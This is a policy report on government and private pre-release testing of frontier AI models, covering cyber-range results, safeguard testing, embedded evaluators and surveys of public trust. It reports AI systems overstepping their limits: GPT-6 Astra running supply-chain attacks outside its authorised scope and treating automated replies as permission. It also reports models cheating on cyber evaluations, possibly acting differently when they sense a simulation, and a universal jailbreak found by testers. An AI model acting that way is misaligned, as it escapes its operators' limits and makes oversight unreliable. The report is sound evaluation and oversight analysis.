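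The institute also gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did three times, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. Mythos Preview failed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT systems that came first.

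None of the practice networks had anyone defending them, so UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

Anthropic already knew that the model was dangerous. It had withheld the model from the public and launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts. UK AISI does not claim any part in the decision to withhold the model. Its results helped Anthropic because some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and outsiders could use the institute's figures to check its claims.

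A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to findings quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. Two models that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success at Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

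OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as the first Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and scored 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The institute had given Mythos Preview 73% in April, more than four points above its score here, so GPT-5.5's lead of about three points means very little. In July the institute also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes raw success rates harder to interpret.

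The two companies nevertheless made opposite decisions about release. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected users, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available, as Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted in May. So a government's measurement of capability did not settle whether either company would release its model, though a developer that relies on safeguards can reasonably release a model that another would hold back.

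UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. In six hours of expert work, according to The New York Times, it developed a universal jailbreak that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request on a list supplied by OpenAI. The institute had found a gap in protection against a risk that OpenAI had evidently considered. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not confirm that the final version worked, because of what Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* calls a configuration issue. The test led to repairs, but a second test of the repaired system, the most important part for an outsider, is missing.

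These tests gave the government information that the developers did not particularly need. The AI Security Institute had estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. The institute uses these estimates to help governments prepare, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, turns such findings into advice for businesses.

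### The Astra models

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026, and published its findings on 28 September. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, the testers gave the model a simulated security task, set limits on which systems it could attack, and recorded whether it respected them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete software supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) outside those limits in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

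The institute then rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, but Astra still occasionally crossed them. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The institute considered the test's main limitation to be that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It also thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

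OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion from its own tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In UK AISI's tests, however, Astra completed forbidden attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

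Both results could be accurate. A model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse when someone gives it a hacking task. The institute's figure counts completed attacks, so some of the increase could be because the model is better at finishing attacks, rather than more willing to start them. But a customer who read only the system card would have had too favourable an impression of Astra. The institute's test corrected that impression, which benefited the public but might not have been what the developer wanted.

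OpenAI knew about the general problem before the institute published. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July during an internal test, and the system card describes the strict controls that followed. For the release, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with software tools, even though this takes significant computing power. It says it added this system because of its experience using Astra internally. The card's revisions up to 29 September clarify that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, but none mentions UK AISI. The institute may well have influenced OpenAI in private, but there is no public evidence that it did.

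OpenAI's own staff had already concluded that Astra was exceptionally good at hacking. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI's investigation placed the model at the "critical" level of the company's internal risk scale, the first of its models to reach that level. The results of UK AISI's most difficult cyber test, published on 1 December, supported this conclusion. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

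GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The tested models had no safeguards and faced automated protection but no human defenders. A network configuration mistake also gave them a better starting position than the institute intended.

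GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for almost three months by then, so this result could not have affected its release. The published accounts mention no change by OpenAI in response. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It added that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

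### Specialist and secret knowledge

A developer can also gain from the people a government brings to a test, whatever the test finds. For the evaluation of o1, CAISI had help from the NSA and CISA on cyber, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security on biology. The TRAINS taskforce brings together the same kinds of specialists. US AISI and UK AISI do not describe what the specialists contributed, and CAISI's published cyber score for o1 came from challenges that anyone can download. If the agencies' knowledge gave OpenAI something it could not have bought, it was probably through private conversations or unpublished results.

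The British institute's expertise was more visible. OpenAI credited the UK AISI team with combining knowledge of biosecurity with skill at attacking AI systems, and with using details of the safeguards' design to build better attacks. People with such skills are scarce, but some work outside government. UK AISI itself used a private American security company, SpecterOps, to build Zero Energy, and had the NCSC help review the security design.

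Nuclear weapons expertise is the strongest example of knowledge that a private company cannot hire. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for nuclear weapons work. Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024, four months before it signed its agreement with CAISI. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.

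Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. From those figures, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a much larger share than in ordinary use. If about 100 of the prompts were harmless, finding no false positives among them would still be consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

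This matters because real conversations about building a nuclear weapon are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. Anthropic did find false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of its traffic, for example in conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

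Although the work took place in a secure environment, the NNSA put its knowledge into a form that people without access to the secrets could use. Anthropic therefore gained a new safeguard that it could hardly have built alone, rather than just an unexplained warning. Whether CAISI's tests in classified settings lead to similar help is unknown.

The classifier is weak evidence for the value of a testing agreement, however, because the work began before Anthropic had one and involved a different agency, the NNSA. Anthropic also planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A company that never signs with CAISI might get much the same benefit by asking the NNSA directly, if the NNSA agreed and had enough staff.

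### What outsiders cannot see

Published tests are a small, selected part of the work. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists almost a hundred posts between February 2024 and October 2026, but only about half a dozen are devoted to testing a named model at or near its release by a company with an agreement. One covers the alignment of several Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5. None is devoted to a Gemini model, although The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in Gemini too. Outsiders have also seen results for only some of CAISI's evaluations.

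Both the institutes and the companies influence what becomes public. The institutes can withhold findings that would help an attacker, and they have good reason to keep some biology results private. The companies wrote the only detailed accounts of the 2025 repairs. This selection could make testing look better or worse than it is. Neither side would be eager to announce that a company had ignored a warning. A company might also say nothing about delaying a launch for a month because of a government finding, so the public record could omit the most valuable kind of result.

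Developers also decide which models the institutes can test. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that neither side explained why. Anthropic had restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations as well, but had let the institute test it.

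The hardest problem in judging the effect of testing is that no similar untested model exists for comparison. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute's reports may have contributed to this, but the companies also had commercial reasons to improve their safeguards and many other testers, so they might have done so on their own.

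Mythos 5.1 offers the closest available comparison between models with and without pre-release testing by an institute, but it is a poor one. UK AISI did not test the model before release, and Anthropic's own assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. But Anthropic had made changes after the unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, so the institute's earlier work may have contributed to the improvement. In a better comparison, a developer would submit only one of two similar models to an institute for pre-release testing, and a third party would attack both after release. No developer or institute has published such an experiment, and a company that believed the tests were useful would have little reason to leave a model out.

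## What a developer can obtain without an agreement

The 2025 repairs to safeguards show that an institute can help a developer, but such help gives a developer that has not signed a reason to do so only if it cannot get similar help elsewhere. Some of that help is free to everyone, and private evaluators offer close substitutes for much of the rest.

### Free tools, methods and findings

UK AISI gives away its methods as well as its Inspect software. *Science of Evaluations*, a collection of its posts, includes a protocol for elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Another post explains how to check the reliability of "autograders", the models that mark other models' answers. A developer with competent staff could copy much of this procedure and keep the results to itself.

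A developer without an agreement can also read the institute's general findings for free. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results from its tests of frontier models. The report shows which abilities are improving across the industry, but not where the developer's own model is weak.

The questions in DualChem, Scale's chemistry test, are private, but a developer without an agreement can still use the findings. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but FedScoop reports that they found no such pattern. A developer could write its own questions to check its model for the same fault.

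Companies can also work with CAISI without handing over a model, as Scale did under a joint research agreement. More than 200 organisations joined NIST's AI safety consortium when it began, according to Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal safety effort at NIST in 2023 (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). Most had no frontier model to submit.

### Government tests of models whose makers never signed

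CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models whose makers have announced no agreement with it. They include DeepSeek's models, which it evaluated in 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025.

The fullest recent example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, with plans to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes tested it together, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 tasks in which a model must turn known weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks, but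 it never reached the most serious level, which the best models reached in 20 tasks on average.

Moonshot therefore learned much of what a signatory would learn about its model's cyber abilities, without giving anything in return. The testing was less complete than a signatory's because the way Moonshot hosted the model meant the institutes could run only some of their tests. The results also came out when the model was already in use, and rivals and attackers could read them at the same time as Moonshot's customers. Moonshot then had only four days to fix any problems before the planned release of the weights.

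Testing without an agreement can also hurt a developer. CAISI announced in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and warned that their shortcomings might put consumers and national security at risk. A developer that signs an agreement can expect CAISI to share its findings in confidence, so avoiding such an announcement may be a benefit of signing. But CAISI's duties include assessing foreign systems, and it might not treat an American developer that declined to sign the same way.

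A government can also learn more about an open-weight model than a closed one without the developer's help. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which a developer with private weights and no agreement could refuse to arrange. A developer that publishes its weights cannot prevent such testing, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

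### Private and non-profit evaluators

A developer without an agreement that wants findings before release can ask a private evaluator. METR, a non-profit, was doing this work before either institute existed. The earliest evaluation on its list, of GPT-4 and Claude, dates from March 2023. METR also names Meta and Amazon as past partners, neither of which was among the five companies whose agreements CAISI had announced by May 2026. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their makers' involvement, as CAISI has done with Chinese models.

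Among the more specialised groups, SecureBio works on biological risks, Apollo Research and Transluce study behaviour such as deception, and Irregular builds cyber challenges, some of which UK AISI has used in its own research. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it invites outside evaluators because they help validate its safety claims, protect it against blind spots and build trust. A developer might hope to get nearly the same benefits from a government.

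Private evaluators can publish quickly. METR's reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are dated the day each model came out, whereas CAISI and UK AISI published their o1 results 13 days after launch. But METR's report on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared about six weeks after the institutes' o1 report.

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to criticise that developer, and private groups deal with this in different ways. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free tokens. AVERI, which audits AI companies, follows a similar rule. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MINT took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier companies, but accepts credits for using their models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but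 said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Refusing payment seems to leave METR free to criticise. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February and found it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. This criticism is blunter than anything CAISI has published about an American developer's reasoning.

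METR judged the company's argument as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for outsiders to assess companies' safety and security practices. The published testing agreements mostly concern models, so a developer that wants an outside opinion on its procedures may do better with a private auditor.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company's offices, and Sam Altman said that month that OpenAI would do the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch a model develop during training and talk directly to the people building it.

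In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR may object publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, describes METR as the only group with this level of access, while SecureBio carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

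A METR study published on 5 November, which began before the embedding and was separate from it, suggests how much such access can reveal. METR used Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check.

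OpenAI's programme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and some of OpenAI's unpublished evaluations. OpenAI decides on any requests for more, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

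Transluce itself wrote that this was "not comparable" to employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Apollo would spend four months at the company, but that OpenAI could withhold information and choose which staff Apollo spoke to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had started at all and had picked credible groups, but concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge.

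Even so, these arrangements cover parts of a company, such as the training of its models, that the institutes' work reportedly does not. Taylor thinks the American effort went wrong here from the start because it needed teams working inside the laboratories, and the staff it hired had neither the money nor the access.

None of this requires a testing agreement, so a developer without one could invite METR now. But the two companies that made the pledge were also the first to sign with CAISI, so they may not see embedded evaluators as a replacement for government testing. Anthropic's behaviour is ambiguous, because it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release in the same month that it made its pledge.

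### Who can afford a thorough test

Whoever runs a test has to decide how long to let the model keep trying. UK AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, compared models' results under different token budgets. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

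The institute's headline measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. When the institute raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so low-budget tests understate the abilities of the models that matter most by the widest margin. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) points out that such tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

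More tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

Testing is still inexpensive by the industry's standards. In research from March 2026, the AI Security Institute found that a single run on Irregular's challenges cost from under $1 to nearly $100, with most of the hard ones costing up to $20. An evaluator that gave a model ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would spend $20,000 at $20 a run, or $100,000 at $100 a run. Any frontier developer can afford that, but a hundred of the $100,000 tests would use up CAISI's entire reported budget of $10 million before it paid any staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year for the AI readiness work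 assigned to it by the administration's AI Action Plan.

Non-profit evaluators often rely on the developer for tokens. OpenAI, for example, is covering Transluce's computing costs. A developer that wanted a reassuring score could get one by limiting the evaluator's tokens, and a reader who did not know the budget would not notice. There is no evidence that any company has done this. UK AISI is less exposed to this risk because it has its own money and computing, though it still needs the developer's permission to run a closed model for as long as it likes.

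Skilled people are scarcer than tokens. UK AISI's hardest cyber test took five months to build but cost a few hundred dollars a run. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Together, that would average at least $400 million a year, about four times the combined annual budgets of UK AISI and CAISI.

### What only a government can supply

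| | UK AISI and CAISI | Private and non-profit evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Classified knowledge | Yes, through security agencies and weapons specialists | Usually none |
| Independence from the developer's money | Public funding, though governments also court the companies for investment | Varies: METR takes no fee but uses donated tokens; Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Depth of access | Near-final models, often with reduced safeguards; reportedly little about training | From a handful of approved models to access close to an employee's |
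| Speed | Results on Kimi K3 a week after release; on o1, 13 days after | METR published on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on launch day |
| Cost to the developer | Staff time and access; no published fee | From computing costs alone to a planned $1 billion over five years |
| Publication | The institute decides; classified results stay secret | Depends on the contract; some groups need the developer's permission |

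Classified knowledge is the clearest example in the table of a benefit that only the government can provide, and an official answer on whether a model is covered under Executive Order 14409 is another. But neither strictly requires an agreement with CAISI, because other agencies did the nuclear work with Anthropic and run the review under the order.

A developer without an agreement can probably buy much of the rest from private testers. Good private teams can look for jailbreaks and measure cyber abilities before release, but UK AISI's red team may be better than the teams a developer could hire. Nobody has published a comparison in which a government team and a private one spent the same time attacking the same model. Private testing also carries a risk of accidents. OpenAI has disclosed accidents in outside cyber tests, including a test that UK AISI ran.

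Price and availability make the institutes more attractive to some developers than to others. Anthropic can afford Accenture and has METR on site. A smaller company might find that the best private evaluators are busy with larger companies, so a free test by UK AISI could be very valuable to it, if the institute had time to do one.

Two proposals would leave governments with less to withhold from developers that don't sign agreements. Taylor wants CAISI to publish a set of evaluations that anyone can use, alongside its classified ones. This would let outsiders check CAISI's work but would also give those developers more for free. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by the frontier companies, that would test models up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that the testing would then take place inside the institutions being tested. If the body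 worked, companies could get pre-deployment testing from it and would need a government mainly for its classified information.

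## Whether government testing makes a developer more trusted

A private evaluator may find the same flaws as a government institute, but only an institute's test lets a developer say that a government has examined its model. This could earn the developer trust from the public, from customers, and from the officials who can restrict its products. Companies behave as if it does, but there appears to be no published study of whether a UK AISI or CAISI test changed anyone's opinion of a developer. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about who ought to test AI and from experiments with invented certification labels.

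### How developers use the tests

When Microsoft signed with CAISI in May 2026, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that rigorous testing was "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* also quotes her on more practical reasons, such as checking that systems work as intended and staying ahead of criminals who might misuse them. Crampton was describing testing in general, so her statement doesn't show that Microsoft expected a government's involvement to win it customers. However, Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with UK AISI, and one institute would probably have been enough if it only wanted to find flaws.

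Developers also cite the tests in their system cards. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Listing a flaw can win trust because it shows that a capable outsider examined the model closely, and it lets the company describe the repair. OpenAI's 2024 o1 card, by contrast, left out the institutes' results.

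OpenAI has also tried to protect CAISI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that the company had talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. By August it had asked policymakers for more money for the centre, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. OpenAI probably sees some value in CAISI's tests, but not necessarily because they make it more trusted. The alternative was review by security agencies, which might judge a model risky and slow its release, and OpenAI may prefer a civilian tester that can't slow releases.

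Smaller labs fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models, but no developer appears to have published sales figures or customer research that would test this prediction.

### Surveys on who should test AI

Five American surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked people whom they would trust to test or oversee AI, or how much testing they wanted. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup poll. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used a panel run by the research organisation RAND. The other three are Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

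| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Nationally representative US adults, 2025 | Who should test AI systems before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate advanced AI? | "None of the above" was the most common answer; most who named an institution chose a multinational or public-private partnership |
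| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | How much confidence do you have in each of these? | Little or none in the government to regulate AI effectively, 67%; little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly, 59% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Do you support government safety testing of AI models? | Support 59%, oppose 23%, not sure 18% |
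| AI Policy Institute | Same | Should government review before release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |

People prefer almost any outside tester to the company itself, but they don't rank the government first. Brundage and colleagues also read recent polling as showing that Americans prefer independent experts to direct government testing. The Gallup figures fit that reading, but they add up to more than 100%, so respondents could choose several answers. Some may also have thought of government scientists as independent experts. UK AISI's staff, many of whom came from AI companies and universities, could fit either description. In 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation,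 a British government body, found that 76% of people in the UK agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI.

The AI Policy Institute's question about government testing included supporters' argument that it would catch serious risks before release and critics' argument that it could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI. Republicans were more supportive (65%) than Democrats (56%). The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that support for oversight across eight questions ranged from 59% to 78%. All eight asked about policy, so they don't show whether voters would trust a tested company more. Most voters think review should be compulsory, so they may also give a company little credit for volunteering.

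More than half of Verasight's respondents said they didn't know enough to choose between the government and Anthropic. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute. If British and American awareness is similar, most of the public can't give a developer credit for being tested, because they don't know the tester exists. Journalists, officials and corporate security teams are a likelier audience.

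Trust in a government also depends on who runs it. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, according to the Pew Research Center. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. A company that relies on CAISI's reputation therefore risks losing the trust of one party's supporters when the presidency changes hands. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. The two governments with the most established testing programmes are both in these more sceptical regions.

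Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,152 US adults in June 2026, found that trust in AI as a whole remained low and largely unchanged from the year before, although both institutes did a great deal of testing in between. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because a company could gain trust while opinion of the whole industry stayed the same.

### Experiments with certification labels

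De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested whether a label changes trust in an AI system. They asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to screen applicants. Some participants saw a label certifying that the system was trustworthy, and others didn't. In two experiments, with 128 and 232 people, the label raised trust in the system and willingness to use it. Willingness rose by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and by more than 2 in the second. In the second experiment, a label that listed its criteria also raised trust more than a plain one.

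Those samples were small, mostly young, and recruited through social media and direct messages. The third experiment is more informative. It used 846 people chosen to represent the UK population, and some judged low-stakes systems, such as a music recommender, instead of MyJob. The label still raised trust, by 0.8 to 1 point, but it raised willingness to use the system by only about half a point. The effect was similar whether the stakes were high or low.

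The third experiment also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. If government tests worked the same way, holdouts would lose trust as other developers signed, and avoiding that loss would be a benefit only signers received. But the researchers told participants that the second system had no label. Real models carry no such notice, so holdouts would probably lose less trust.

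In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) showed 203 German participants different combinations of certification features. The certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy an application seemed, while self-certification and codes of conduct had almost no effect. For high-risk uses, participants trusted a certificate for the application itself more than one for the development process or the company's management system. This favours the institutes, which mostly test models, over auditors who examine a company's procedures.

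A government test probably earns less trust than these labels did. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had verified that the labelled system met a set of criteria, but UK AISI and CAISI do not issue certifications. The study's fictional certifier was a specialist foundation, so the result is weak evidence about governments. Participants also read about the label next to the product, while most chatbot users never open the system card. Other research covers a different choice. For example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had people compare government regulation with self-regulation in workplaces, policing and warfare, which shows what rules they want but not how they would regard a company that had let a government test its model.

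A direct experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the same model to several groups, varying whether UK AISI, CAISI, a private evaluator or nobody had tested it and whether the results were public. Comparing trust in the developer after government and private testing would show how much of the benefit only government testing provides.

### Advertising a test that approves nothing

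A developer that signs a testing agreement can truthfully advertise that a government institute tested its model without revealing the results, even if the model did terribly. A customer therefore learns only that the company was willing to show its model to the government. Brundage and colleagues report growing public scepticism about "safety-washing", in which companies present themselves as safer than they are. Verasight's respondents were similarly suspicious of the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, with 43% saying the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies and 9% saying they were mainly designed to protect the public. People this wary may well discount a company's account of a private test.

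Independent publication weakens this objection. If an institute can publish what it finds, a company risks embarrassment by submitting a weak model, so outsiders can learn something from a company's willingness to submit. Security experts widely cited UK AISI's findings on Mythos, according to The New York Times. The institute's September report on GPT-6 Astra was much less flattering than OpenAI's own system card. OpenAI may not have welcomed that, but it gives readers a reason to believe the institute's favorable findings.

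UK AISI published its Astra results 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, so early customers had only the company's account. The institute also needs developers' permission to test their next models, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A legal duty to disclose results would reduce both problems. In a Verasight survey, 89% of respondents supported requiring companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems.

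Confidential results are also less useful to a company in a dispute. Brundage and colleagues argue that a favourable audit could help a company defend itself in court or before a regulator by showing that it followed best practice. A developer would struggle to use a government test this way, because a test with no pass mark can't show compliance, and the company could not present a classified result in open court.

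### CAISI's standing in 2026

Favourable test results build trust in a developer only if people believe the tester would also report bad results for any company. In 2026, CAISI gave outsiders several reasons to doubt that it would.

In April, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked at Anthropic. Some officials also blamed the administration's feud with the company, according to an article in the Hindustan Times. If these accounts are right, the White House was choosing the head of a testing office partly by his connection to a company that the office tests. Anthropic would then have reason to worry about how officials would use a bad result, and its rivals' good results would look less impressive.

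Burns's successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, left in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official described the appointment as interim from the start. If so, his departure is better evidence that a permanent director was hard to find than that there was a quarrel. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

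The centre also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department took down the announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, reportedly on the orders of White House officials, according to the Hindustan Times. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Congress was asking about the missing reports in August, after the administration had finished its framework, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre had still not resumed publishing its research.

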